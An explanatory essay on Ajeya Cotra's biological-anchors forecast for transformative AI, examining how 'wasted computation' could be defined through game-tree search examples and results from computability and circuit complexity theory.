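# Useful and Wasted Computation in Estimates of the Compute Needed for Transformative AI

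## Biological anchors and the objection about wasted computation

A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation an AI system will need, based on a biological measurement such as the speed of a human brain. Forecasters use these anchors to estimate when developers could afford to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The reasoning is that some physical process produced human intelligence, so a computer that can perform as many operations as that process took might plausibly produce something comparable.

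The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. One objection is that biology may have performed a great many useless operations. A forecast that counts them all could greatly overestimate the computing power needed, and so put the date too late.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and training

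Computation is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications of two numbers. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) therefore performs 10^24 FLOP. Notation in the literature is inconsistent, and "FLOPS" or "FLOP/S" can mean either the total or the rate, often with only the context to show which.

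A FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to run to do the same job, since the brain itself does no floating-point arithmetic. Published estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

Training a model and running it also take separate amounts of computation. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A neural network starts in a random state. For each of a great many examples, such as a photograph of a dog, it produces a guess, and the training program then adjusts the network's parameters (its internal settings) to make the right answer more likely next time. Running the finished network takes one pass per input, and in a simple design each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per pass. Training takes a pass for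 every example, plus the computation needed to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and had to run all those passes before anyone could use the result. The 2020 report tries to estimate training compute, the total FLOP used to produce the model.

### From Moravec to Cotra

Comparisons between brains and computers are much older than the report. Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts their history in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a partly invented dialogue that attacks the whole approach. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs 10^13 operations per second, based on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would come with them. According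 to Yudkowsky, the hardware half of the prediction was nearly perfect, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. In 2001, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

Both men compared the speed of a working brain with the speed of a machine. Neither included the computation it took to produce the brain. Around 2006, as Yudkowsky recalls it, somebody on the internet tried to estimate that computation by adding up the operations of every brain that existed before modern humans, and got about 10^43. The figure is informal, and Yudkowsky says he remembers it only as "10^40-something". It is also a total, so it can't be used to estimate a date without assuming a speed. One machine running at Kurzweil's rate would need more than 10^19 years to perform that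 many operations.

Cotra's report assigned probabilities to both kinds of quantity. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the specific estimates were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### How the forecast works

The report estimates the year in which an AI project could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report from Epoch AI, splits this into two quantities: how much compute the training run would take with the methods of 2020, and how much compute a project will be able to buy in a given year. Trends in prices and spending help estimate the second. Cotra used six anchors to estimate the first.

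Two of them start from a simple total of computation. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s, her central estimate for a human brain, by the 10^9 seconds between birth and about age 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any moment in the 10^16 seconds or so since the first neurons. She took each ancestor's nervous system to be about as powerful as a nematode worm's, at 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

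The three neural network anchors correspond to no biological process of training. They use the brain only to set the size of the model, and then apply the training costs of 2020:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for human designs being worse than nature's.
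- P is the number of parameters. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks she put it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.
- K and α come from evidence on how the need for data grows with the size of a model. With α at about 0.8, the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.
- H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

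She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, which is why there are three of these anchors. The median horizon is about 32 subjective seconds in the short version, 8.8 hours in the medium one and a year in the long one. The medium version's result of 3 × 10^34 FLOP implies roughly 10^14 examples, each worth nearly nine hours of experience.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of years, but reduces the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains.

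She then turned each anchor into a probability distribution over training compute. She raised the lifetime anchor by a factor of about 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. She left the evolution anchor unchanged. She also ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with a smaller discount for larger amounts. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP, and she reasoned that if that much or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it or at least made a great deal of money on the way. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and pushed its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

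Finally she weighted the anchors by how plausible she found each one. The medians and weights below are those of the report itself.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
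| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, weeks to years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

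The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For the last row, the model includes the pessimistic assumption that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

These are requirements for 2020, and they fall as researchers find better methods. Cotra's evidence for the rate of decline included a study of computer vision, where the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had dropped 44-fold since 2012. She assumed a slower rate, with requirements halving roughly every two to three years, and limited the total gain. The fourth part of the report sets a separate limit for each anchor. By 2100, the lifetime requirement falls by two orders of magnitude and the evolution requirement by five, from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP.

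The other half of the comparison is how much computation a project can buy. In Epoch AI's summary, the assumptions are that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has dropped by six orders of magnitude, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Dividing the budget by the price gives the FLOP a project can afford each year. The probability that the compute for transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of that year's requirement distribution below this amount.

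Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the headline results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other summaries differ slightly. Karnofsky gives more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the report's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, puts the best-guess model at about 46% by 2050, the year Cotra named as her own median. Alexander's later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's assessment that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, has since grown faster than Cotra assumed.

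### Equal counts, unequal work

The anchors are based on counts of all the operations a brain or a lineage performed, including those that achieved nothing. For example, suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from one to a million and prints the sum, which takes just under 10^6 additions. A second program computes the same sum a thousand times, discards the first 999 answers and prints the last. It performs nearly 10^9 additions to produce the same output.

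Suppose a forecaster knows only that the second program made a billion additions, and concludes that nobody will have that sum until a computer can make a billion additions at an affordable price. This overestimates the capacity needed by a factor of 1,000. The ratio of total operations to useful ones, here 1,000, is the waste factor. A third program that adds up a billion different numbers once each would have the same operation count as the second, but a thousand times as many useful additions.

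The evolution anchor may well contain something like the thousandfold loop. Most of its 10^41 FLOP comes from multiplying a very small nervous system by a very large population, and Cotra herself thought the populations were probably "far too large from a computational-efficiency standpoint". Their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support, and nothing adjusted it to produce intelligence with less computation. She also pointed out that survival is a noisy test of ability, and that engineers could design less noisy ones.

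Wasted computation would also affect the neural network anchors, although they don't add up past computation. They base F on the brain's computing speed, and much of what a brain computes may contribute nothing to thought. An error in F is compounded because a larger F also means more parameters, which need more data. Cotra estimates that changing F by one order of magnitude changes the training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

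However, engineers' methods also waste operations, which raises the estimate. If engineers need ten operations for each useful one in the biological process, the estimate has to include all ten. The report makes several allowances for this, such as the factor of ten in the size of the model and the factor of 1,000 on the lifetime anchor. It makes none for the evolution anchor, so that anchor's median is right only if human methods are about as wasteful as natural selection was. Cotra did not quite believe they would be, because she saw fairly simple ways to improve on evolution. She left the anchor alone, a choice she described as a fudge, partly to make up for computation that her tally might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

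The objection about waste is narrower than Yudkowsky's objection to the method, because it accepts that a better count could help if someone can say which operations to leave out. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled builder could make a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use, so he thinks even a perfect count of useful operations would not fix the forecast. He compares the method to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently, and he thinks the same is true of computation.

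This is easy for the summing programs, since anyone can read the code and knows what answer it should give. Even so, whether a computation counts as wasted can depend on details. Suppose the machine makes occasional random errors, and the second program is changed to compare its thousand answers and print the most common one. The additions are the same as before, and most of them still repeat earlier work, but the repetition now makes the printed answer more reliable. Neurons are noisy too, and nobody has the source code for a brain or for evolution, so an estimate of their waste needs to define what makes an operation necessary.

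## Four ways to define a wasted operation

There are at least four reasonable definitions:

- Deletion: an operation is wasted if the output stays the same without it.
- Reference algorithm: someone names an algorithm, and every operation that this algorithm does not require is wasted.
- Best known method: every operation beyond the cheapest method that people knew at a given date is wasted.
- Least possible: every operation beyond the cheapest method that could exist is wasted, even if nobody has found that method.

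A program that searches through the moves of a board game is a convenient test for all four, because the counts are exact.

### Searching a game tree

Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead, two by White and two by Black, and each position allows 35 moves, which is about average for chess. The possible sequences form a tree with 35^4 = 1,500,625 end positions. The simplest program, a full search, scores every end position, with higher scores better for White, and then works backwards. It keeps the lowest score where it is Black's turn and the highest where it is White's. The number left at the top is the score White gets if both sides play their best moves.

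Alpha-beta pruning finds the same number with less work. Suppose the program has found that one of White's options, a knight move, is worth 3 points. It then examines a queen move and finds that one of Black's replies holds White to 1 point. Black has 34 other replies, but none of them can make the queen move worth more than 1 point, because Black can always choose the reply already found. White will therefore prefer the knight move, and the program can skip the 34 replies and the 34 × 35^2 = 41,650 end positions that follow from them.

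The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With the worst ordering, it may skip nothing. If it always tries the best move first, it scores only 2 × 35^2 − 1 = 2,449 end positions. To show that White can get at least 3 points, the program needs one good White move at each turn but has to check all 35 Black replies, which makes 35 × 35 = 1,225 end positions. It needs another 1,225 to show that Black can hold White to 3 points, because it has to find one good Black reply to each of the 35 White moves at each turn. The formula subtracts 1 because the position reached when both sides play their best moves is in both sets.

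If scoring an end position counts as one operation, the full search performs about 613 times as many operations as the ideal pruned search.

### Deletion

The deletion test has a problem with backup calculations. Suppose a control program runs the same calculation on two identical processors and uses whichever answer arrives first. Removing either calculation leaves the output unchanged, so both are wasted under this test, but removing both leaves no output. Because the test considers one operation at a time, it doesn't show which operations can be removed together.

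The same thing happens in the game tree. Say White has a tempting but bad move, and Black has two replies that each refute it. The full search scores the positions after both replies. If the search skipped only one reply, the program would still reject the move, but if it skipped both, the program would recommend the move.

One fix is to look for the largest set of operations that could all be removed together. For the two processors, this gives a sensible total, since one of the two calculations is unnecessary, but it doesn't determine which one. Finding the largest set is also hard, because a program with only 100 operations has 2^100 possible sets, or about 10^30.

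Hindsight creates a worse problem, because someone who already knows the best moves can delete every other branch of the tree. The program then evaluates one end position and still returns 3, so the other 1,500,624 evaluations appear wasted. A program that printed "3" without searching would do just as well, but both shortened programs would fail on a different starting position. The test therefore has to require the right output for every position the program might face, and an evaluation that changes nothing in one game may decide another. Applying the same hindsight to evolution would keep the direct ancestors of modern humans and count all other animals as waste, though nothing at the time showed which animals those ancestors would be.

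### A reference algorithm

Naming a reference algorithm removes the ambiguity. A full search requires 1,500,625 evaluations. If that is the reference, a program that performs exactly those evaluations has a waste factor of 1, and one that scores every position twice has a waste factor of 2. If the reference is alpha-beta pruning with ideal ordering, which requires only 2,449 evaluations, the full search has a waste factor of about 613. Engineers use this kind of definition when they report how much of an AI chip's capacity goes into useful work.

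The figure is exact and reproducible, but it's only as informative as the choice of reference. Measured against a full search, the pruned program has a waste factor of about 0.0016. The factor is this low because full search is a poor algorithm that performs far more operations than the task requires.

A reference can also mislead when operations in one place save operations elsewhere. According to Cotra, typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A simple feedforward network needs about two, while convolutional networks, a design common in image processing, need many more. Measured against the simple network, most of a convolutional network's arithmetic looks wasted. But Cotra expected researchers to increase the ratio if they could, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. In her formula, a model that runs at the same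 speed with a tenth of the parameters performs ten times as many operations per parameter, but it needs about 6.3 times (10^0.8) fewer examples and therefore 6.3 times less compute to train.

The ratio of operations to parameters can vary far beyond that range. Cotra mentions Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, as a largely conventional program with some learned parameters in the part that scored positions. At the other extreme, mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of their parameters on each input. So the ratio has no natural reference value.

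### The best method known at a date

Under the best-known definition, the other 1,498,176 evaluations weren't wasted before anyone invented pruning, because a programmer who wanted the guaranteed score and knew only the full search had to score every position. The same program became wasteful once people knew about pruning.

Even then, 2,449 is a slightly unfair standard. It requires trying the best move first, and anyone who already knew the best moves would hardly need the search. Real programs estimate a good order, sometimes with a shallower search that adds computation, so the best practical method's count lies somewhere between 2,449 and 1,500,625.

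Cotra's "year Y compute requirements" are a version of this definition. For a given year, they are the amount of computation a good research team would have to buy to train a transformative model, if it had a few years to work on the problem and unlimited money. The medians for 2020 in her forecast are estimates of this quantity.

The definition is elaborate because nobody had trained such a model. Anyone can look up roughly how much computation went into GPT-3, but the amount needed for a transformative model is hypothetical. Removing any of these conditions would change the answer or leave the question without one.

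The year matters because methods improve. A human brain ran at the same speed in 1980 as in 2020, so an estimate taken straight from the brain would be the same for both years and would leave out the compute saved by forty years of research. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said she arrived at a model ten times the size of the brain by subtracting one order of magnitude, because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, and then adding about two for the shortcomings of human designs. Cameras, for example, are bulkier and more expensive than eyes for the sharpness they deliver, though they are catching up. The factor of ten is therefore a judgement about engineering in 2020 and should shrink as designs improve.

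Because the definition gives the team an unlimited budget, the compute requirement doesn't depend on the price of compute. Cotra uses 10^17 FLOP per dollar as an optimistic figure for 2020. At that price, the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of the medium-horizon anchor would cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, several thousand times the yearly output of the world economy. If the definition limited the team to what it could afford, the team couldn't buy that much compute, and the definition would yield no requirement.

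The time limit is the main thing keeping the definition stable. A team with no time could only run existing programs on more hardware, and perhaps none of those would become transformative at any size. If the team had unlimited time, it could continue its research until it found the method that needs the least compute, and the best-known definition would become the least-possible one. "A few years" falls between these extremes, but it leaves a good deal to judgement, because someone has to guess what a good team would discover in that time.

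The output also needs a definition. Both chess programs have to return the same number, whereas many different models could count as transformative. Cotra counts a model as transformative if it makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. A model could meet this standard while being superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

She also estimated the compute for a smaller task that nobody had done, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed at least 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second (between a bee and a mouse) and a horizon of one hour. Her scaling formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million, and she thought that cost was enough to explain why nobody had done it by 2020. The reference algorithm in this estimate is a larger version of existing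 types of network. If that would work, the most efficient method known in 2020 needed no more compute than she estimated, and it may have needed less, since a good team might have known a better method.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo reverses the question by fixing the amount of compute. He asks what people could build with the algorithms and ideas of 2020 if they had a trillion times more compute, and how likely the result is to be transformative. In a comment on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he describes Cotra's framework in the same terms, as starting from the extra compute needed given 2020's knowledge. The advantage of his version is that people only need to judge whether any recipe would work within the stated amount, without finding the one that uses the least compute.

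Yudkowsky agrees that the requirement depends on knowledge, and he thinks this ruins the forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that nobody can graph the growth of knowledge about AI, or say how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. He tests the idea on the board game Go. If requirements halve every two to three years, programmers with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016. He finds this absurd, because deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

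His example is a good argument against a smooth trend but a weaker one against the definition itself, because some amount of computation would have been enough in 2006. Programmers already knew how to search exhaustively, and an exhaustive search would play perfectly. But Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so a requirement can be well defined and still be useless. The few years of research that Cotra allows would presumably lower the figure a lot if a good team in 2006 with unlimited hardware would have found some of the later methods, though nobody knows how many it would have found.

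An estimate based on the best known algorithms also goes out of date as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress Cotra assumes, a compute requirement estimated for 2020 would be four to eight times too high by 2026, and faster progress would make the error larger.

### The least possible

Solving the game tree takes at least 2,449 evaluations if scoring an end position is the only way to learn anything about it. Any method has to establish both that White can get 3 points and that Black can hold White to 3, and with arbitrary scores this can't be done in fewer evaluations. By this standard, the full search wasted 1,498,176 evaluations even before anyone knew how to avoid them.

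That minimum depends on the proviso. In real chess, different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so a program that recognises repeats can score each position once. A program might also use general facts about chess to dismiss whole groups of positions. Each shortcut lowers the minimum, and nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance. For most tasks the minimum is unknown, and theorists have proved that no general procedure can find it.

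Yudkowsky is certain that the human brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, which implies a waste factor above 100 under the least-possible definition. He supports this with general arguments about biology and computing hardware but doesn't calculate the minimum. It is easy to believe that the brain falls short of the optimum, since evolution had no particular reason to reach it, but the factor of 100 is his own judgement.

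### The same task on different machines

This section has so far treated all operations as alike and varied only their number. But brains and chips perform different kinds of operation, and a method that is efficient on one machine can be inefficient or useless on another.

Timing is one difference. A machine that performs 1,000 operations one after another in a second can imitate a machine that performs 1,000 at once, but the reverse is not always true, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. Yudkowsky points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and that, by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything a brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. He compares this to running a spreadsheet on a computer with a clock speed of 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion processors in parallel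 to respond in time, but that wouldn't make spreadsheets an inherently huge computation.

Pruning has the same weakness, since the program has to finish one branch before it knows whether it can skip part of the next. A single processor that scores 100 positions a second would take over 24 seconds to finish the ideal pruned search. A machine with 1.5 million processors of that speed could score every end position in a hundredth of a second, then compare the scores in a few more steps. A player with one second to move would therefore do better with the full search, even though it scores 613 times as many positions.

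Whether an operation is wasted also depends on how noisy the hardware is, as it did for the summing program that compared its thousand answers. If a component gives the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 99.1% of the time. An exact machine would need only one answer. Yudkowsky gives the example of adding two 16-bit numbers. Neurons could presumably do this exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are noisier. He argues that exact hardware can imitate noisy hardware far more easily than the reverse.

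Precision causes a similar problem in comparisons between computers. A FLOP count treats a multiplication as one operation whether the numbers are short or long. But a machine that can only multiply 8-bit whole numbers needs 8 × 8 = 64 multiplications, plus some additions, to multiply two 64-bit ones. If low precision would give an equally good result, most of the work in a high-precision multiplication is unnecessary, and the FLOP count doesn't show it.

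A waste factor for a brain has to specify the machine that would do the useful part of the work and how quickly it must finish, because any estimate of a brain's speed in FLOP/s already depends on such choices. For example, Cotra's central estimate counts each firing of a synapse as 1 to 10 FLOP.

### Gratuitous waste and ignorance

For a full search of the example tree, on a machine that scores one position at a time, the four definitions give these results:

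| Definition | Wasted evaluations before anyone knew of pruning | Wasted evaluations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No fixed number; up to 1,500,624 with hindsight | No fixed number; up to 1,500,624 with hindsight |
| Reference algorithm | 0 with full search as the reference | 0 or 1,498,176, depending on the reference |
| Best known method | 0 | Up to 1,498,176, depending on move ordering |
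| Least possible | 1,498,176 | 1,498,176 |

A fully specified reference algorithm always gives a number. The best-known definition gives a number for tasks that people have carried out and an estimate for other tasks. The least-possible definition gives a number only in special cases such as this tree, and deletion gives no dependable total.

Only the best-known definition separates gratuitous waste from ordinary ignorance of better methods. Together with the least possible cost, where that is known, it splits the waste into two factors:

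operations performed ÷ least possible = (operations performed ÷ best known) × (best known ÷ least possible)

Suppose a programmer who has never heard of pruning writes a full search that scores every position twice by mistake. It performs 3,001,250 evaluations, about 1,225 times the minimum. A factor of 2 is gratuitous, because the programmer could have avoided it with what people knew at the time. The remaining factor of 613 is due to ignorance. If someone runs the same program after pruning is common knowledge, and has a good way to order the moves, nearly all of the factor of 1,225 is gratuitous.

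In the case of evolution, "best known" can only mean best known to people. To lower the evolution anchor's 2020 estimate of 10^41 FLOP, a forecaster has to identify operations that a good team in 2020 would have known how to leave out, or would have learned to leave out within a few years. Savings that depend on later discoveries belong to algorithmic progress. Cotra's model already lowers the requirement each year to account for that progress, so subtracting those savings from the 2020 figure as well would count them twice.

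## What computability theory says about a least possible cost

The least-possible definition assumes that every task has a minimum operation count. For a task with a finite set of inputs on a specified machine, a minimum does exist, because operation counts are whole numbers and so at least one of the programs that perform the task must have the lowest count. It is less clear whether anyone can find that minimum or whether it measures anything useful. Most of the relevant theorems concern programs that must handle inputs of any length, so they weaken the definition less than they first appear to when the task's inputs are bounded.

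### Whether a piece of code matters

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem named after him in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is giving the same output as a particular other program on every input. The deletion test needs a decision of this kind, because it compares a program with a shortened version of itself.

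The theorem generalises an earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program runs a block of code called Q, throws away Q's result and then prints "1". Q is wasted if removing it leaves the output unchanged, which is the case only if Q eventually stops. If Q runs forever, the program never prints anything, and removing Q makes it print "1". So a procedure that could always tell whether Q is wasted could also tell whether Q stops.

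For example, Q might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and mathematicians failed for more than 250 years to settle the question, which a perfect waste detector would have settled automatically.

Waste is easy to identify in many particular cases, though. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely delete calculations whose results are never used. If a compiler removes code only when it can prove that the code has no effect, it misses some waste but never removes anything useful. The number of operations it saves is therefore a lower bound on the waste.

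The theorem also depends on programs that can run without limit. If a program accepts only 64-bit inputs and must stop within a million steps, a tester can run it on every input, with and without the suspect block, and compare the results. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, so the test would take nearly 600 years at a billion comparisons a second. The difficulty is practical, and a faster computer would reduce it. Brains and lineages of animals also perform a finite number of operations, so Rice's theorem doesn't make it impossible in principle to measure their waste.

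### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. For one such function, every program that takes T steps has an alternative that takes at most log2 T steps, on all but a finite number of inputs. If the first program takes 2^1,000 steps on one of those inputs, the alternative takes at most 1,000. The alternative can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end, so no program's step count can serve as "the operations the task really needs" for such a function.

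Blum built these functions for the proof by going through a list of all possible programs and choosing values that differ from the output of any program that would have computed the function too quickly. The theorem gives no reason to think that playing chess or recognising a face has this property. Nor does it rule out finding an exact minimum for a particular task, such as the 2,449 evaluations for the game tree.

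The endless chain of faster programs is possible only if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Each new program may be slower than the last on small inputs, and the input size at which it becomes faster can grow every time. On any single input, the running time can't keep falling forever, because no program can take fewer than zero steps.

A less exotic speedup theorem matters more for counting operations. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. If a machine with at least two tapes takes f(n) steps on an input of n symbols, then for any constant c another machine can do the same job in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps. With c = 1,000, a computation of a billion steps on a 1,000-symbol input shrinks to about a million steps. The new machine packs many of the old symbols into one, so each step does more work and the total work isn't really reduced.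 As with FLOP counts that ignore precision, a minimum is meaningful only once we specify what a single step can do.

### Levin's universal search

One known method solves problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, in at most a constant multiple of the time the best possible program would take. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the method in 1973. He recalls that it grew out of Andrey Kolmogorov's use of a universal machine to define how much information an object contains.

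The method runs every possible program and gives the shorter ones more time. Each round has twice as many steps as the one before, and a program l bits long gets 2^−l of them. In a round of about a million steps (2^20), a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. The method checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

Suppose the fastest program is l bits long and takes t steps, including the check. The search finds it in the first round whose budget gives it t steps, and all the rounds together take fewer than 2^(l+1) × t steps. For a 30-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, this limit is about 2 × 10^12 steps. The multiplier stays the same however large the problem is, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. *Searching for Bobby Fisher*, a plain-language explanation of the method, rightly calls this constant huge. For a program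 of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, it is about 10^301.

Levin's search is a known method, so the best known method needs at most 10^301 times the least possible compute, but a limit that large rules out almost nothing. The 10^41 operations in Cotra's evolution anchor would let the search reach programs of only about 135 bits, so evolution can't have found the human genome by this kind of blind enumeration.

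Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the computation needed for the search could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially. This is doubtful because every puzzle with a solution also has a program that just prints the solution and is about as long as it. If the growth were polynomial, the search would find this program quickly whenever the solution was short and quick to check. All such puzzles would then be quick to solve, which would mean that P = NP, contrary to what most theorists believe.

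A later variant reduces the factor to 5 by searching for programs together with proofs that they are correct and fast. It excludes programs that have no such proof, so it doesn't contradict Blum's theorem. However, the proof search adds a fixed amount of computation that is far too large for practical use.

### Proven minimums for circuits

Boolean circuits avoid the complications that arise when inputs can be any length. A circuit takes a fixed number of bits and combines them through gates, each of which performs one simple operation, such as AND or OR, on two bits. Every function of n bits has a smallest circuit, and the number of gates in it is a natural definition of "the operations the task needs".

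Anyone with a complete list of the function's outputs could find the smallest circuit by trying all circuits in order of size. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) describes the yes-or-no version of this task, the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which is to decide whether a circuit of at most k gates matches a given list. Trying every circuit quickly becomes impractical, because there are about 10^75 ways to wire 20 gates to 10 inputs, counting duplicates.

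The alternative is to prove a lower bound, meaning a number of gates below which no circuit can work. Good lower bounds are useful even when they fall short of the exact minimum. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from route planning. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%, longer than the shortest possible route. Proving that his route was the shortest took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

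The proven limits for circuits are much looser. Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits (recounted in *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits*, 2021). For 1,000 bits that is about 10^298 gates. But this counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many. For functions that people can name and compute efficiently, *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) gives the best proven lower bound as about 4n gates, or 4,000 for 1,000 bits. The previous record, 3n, stood for more than thirty years.

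Most of these proofs use gate elimination. The prover fixes one input, say to 0, and counts the gates that become unnecessary. For example, an AND gate with a 0 among its inputs always outputs 0, so the circuit doesn't need it. If fixing each input removes at least three gates, a function of n bits needs roughly 3n gates. *A Variant of the VC-dimension* cites a proof that the arguments behind the 3n record can't yield a lower bound of even 5n.

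The 3-SAT problem shows how weak the proven lower bounds can be. The problem is to determine whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. The known algorithms take more than polynomial time in the worst case. Yet Yianni and Allahyar started from an elementary lower bound of n − 1 gates, the number needed to connect n relevant bits to one output, and raised it only to about 2.43n.

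A stronger result may have appeared in November 2026. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers noticed it in a long OpenAI preprint about another subject. The reported result is that a circuit for checking whether all the items in an n-bit list are different needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. That would be the first bound of its kind to grow faster than the input, but nobody had independently verified it by early December. Even if a were 1, the bound for a million-bit list would be only about 20 gates per bit.

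Without proofs, theorists have relied on conjectures about which problems are hard, and these can turn out to be false. Many believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis was to verify OpenAI's proof. By late November, Cook (2026) had reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) build on OpenAI's result in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*. Decades of failure to find a faster algorithm turned out to be weak evidence about the minimum time needed. Levin, writing about an earlier surprise, calls common sense "an unreliable guide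 for hardness of computational problems".

The most relevant example for AI is matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the arithmetic in a neural network. The textbook method uses n^3 multiplications to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, or 64 for 4-by-4 grids. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that Volker Strassen's method needs 49, and that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for complex numbers. For large grids, OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent of n is 9/4, while the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that it is 2, and they can't both be right if they mean the same kind of computation.

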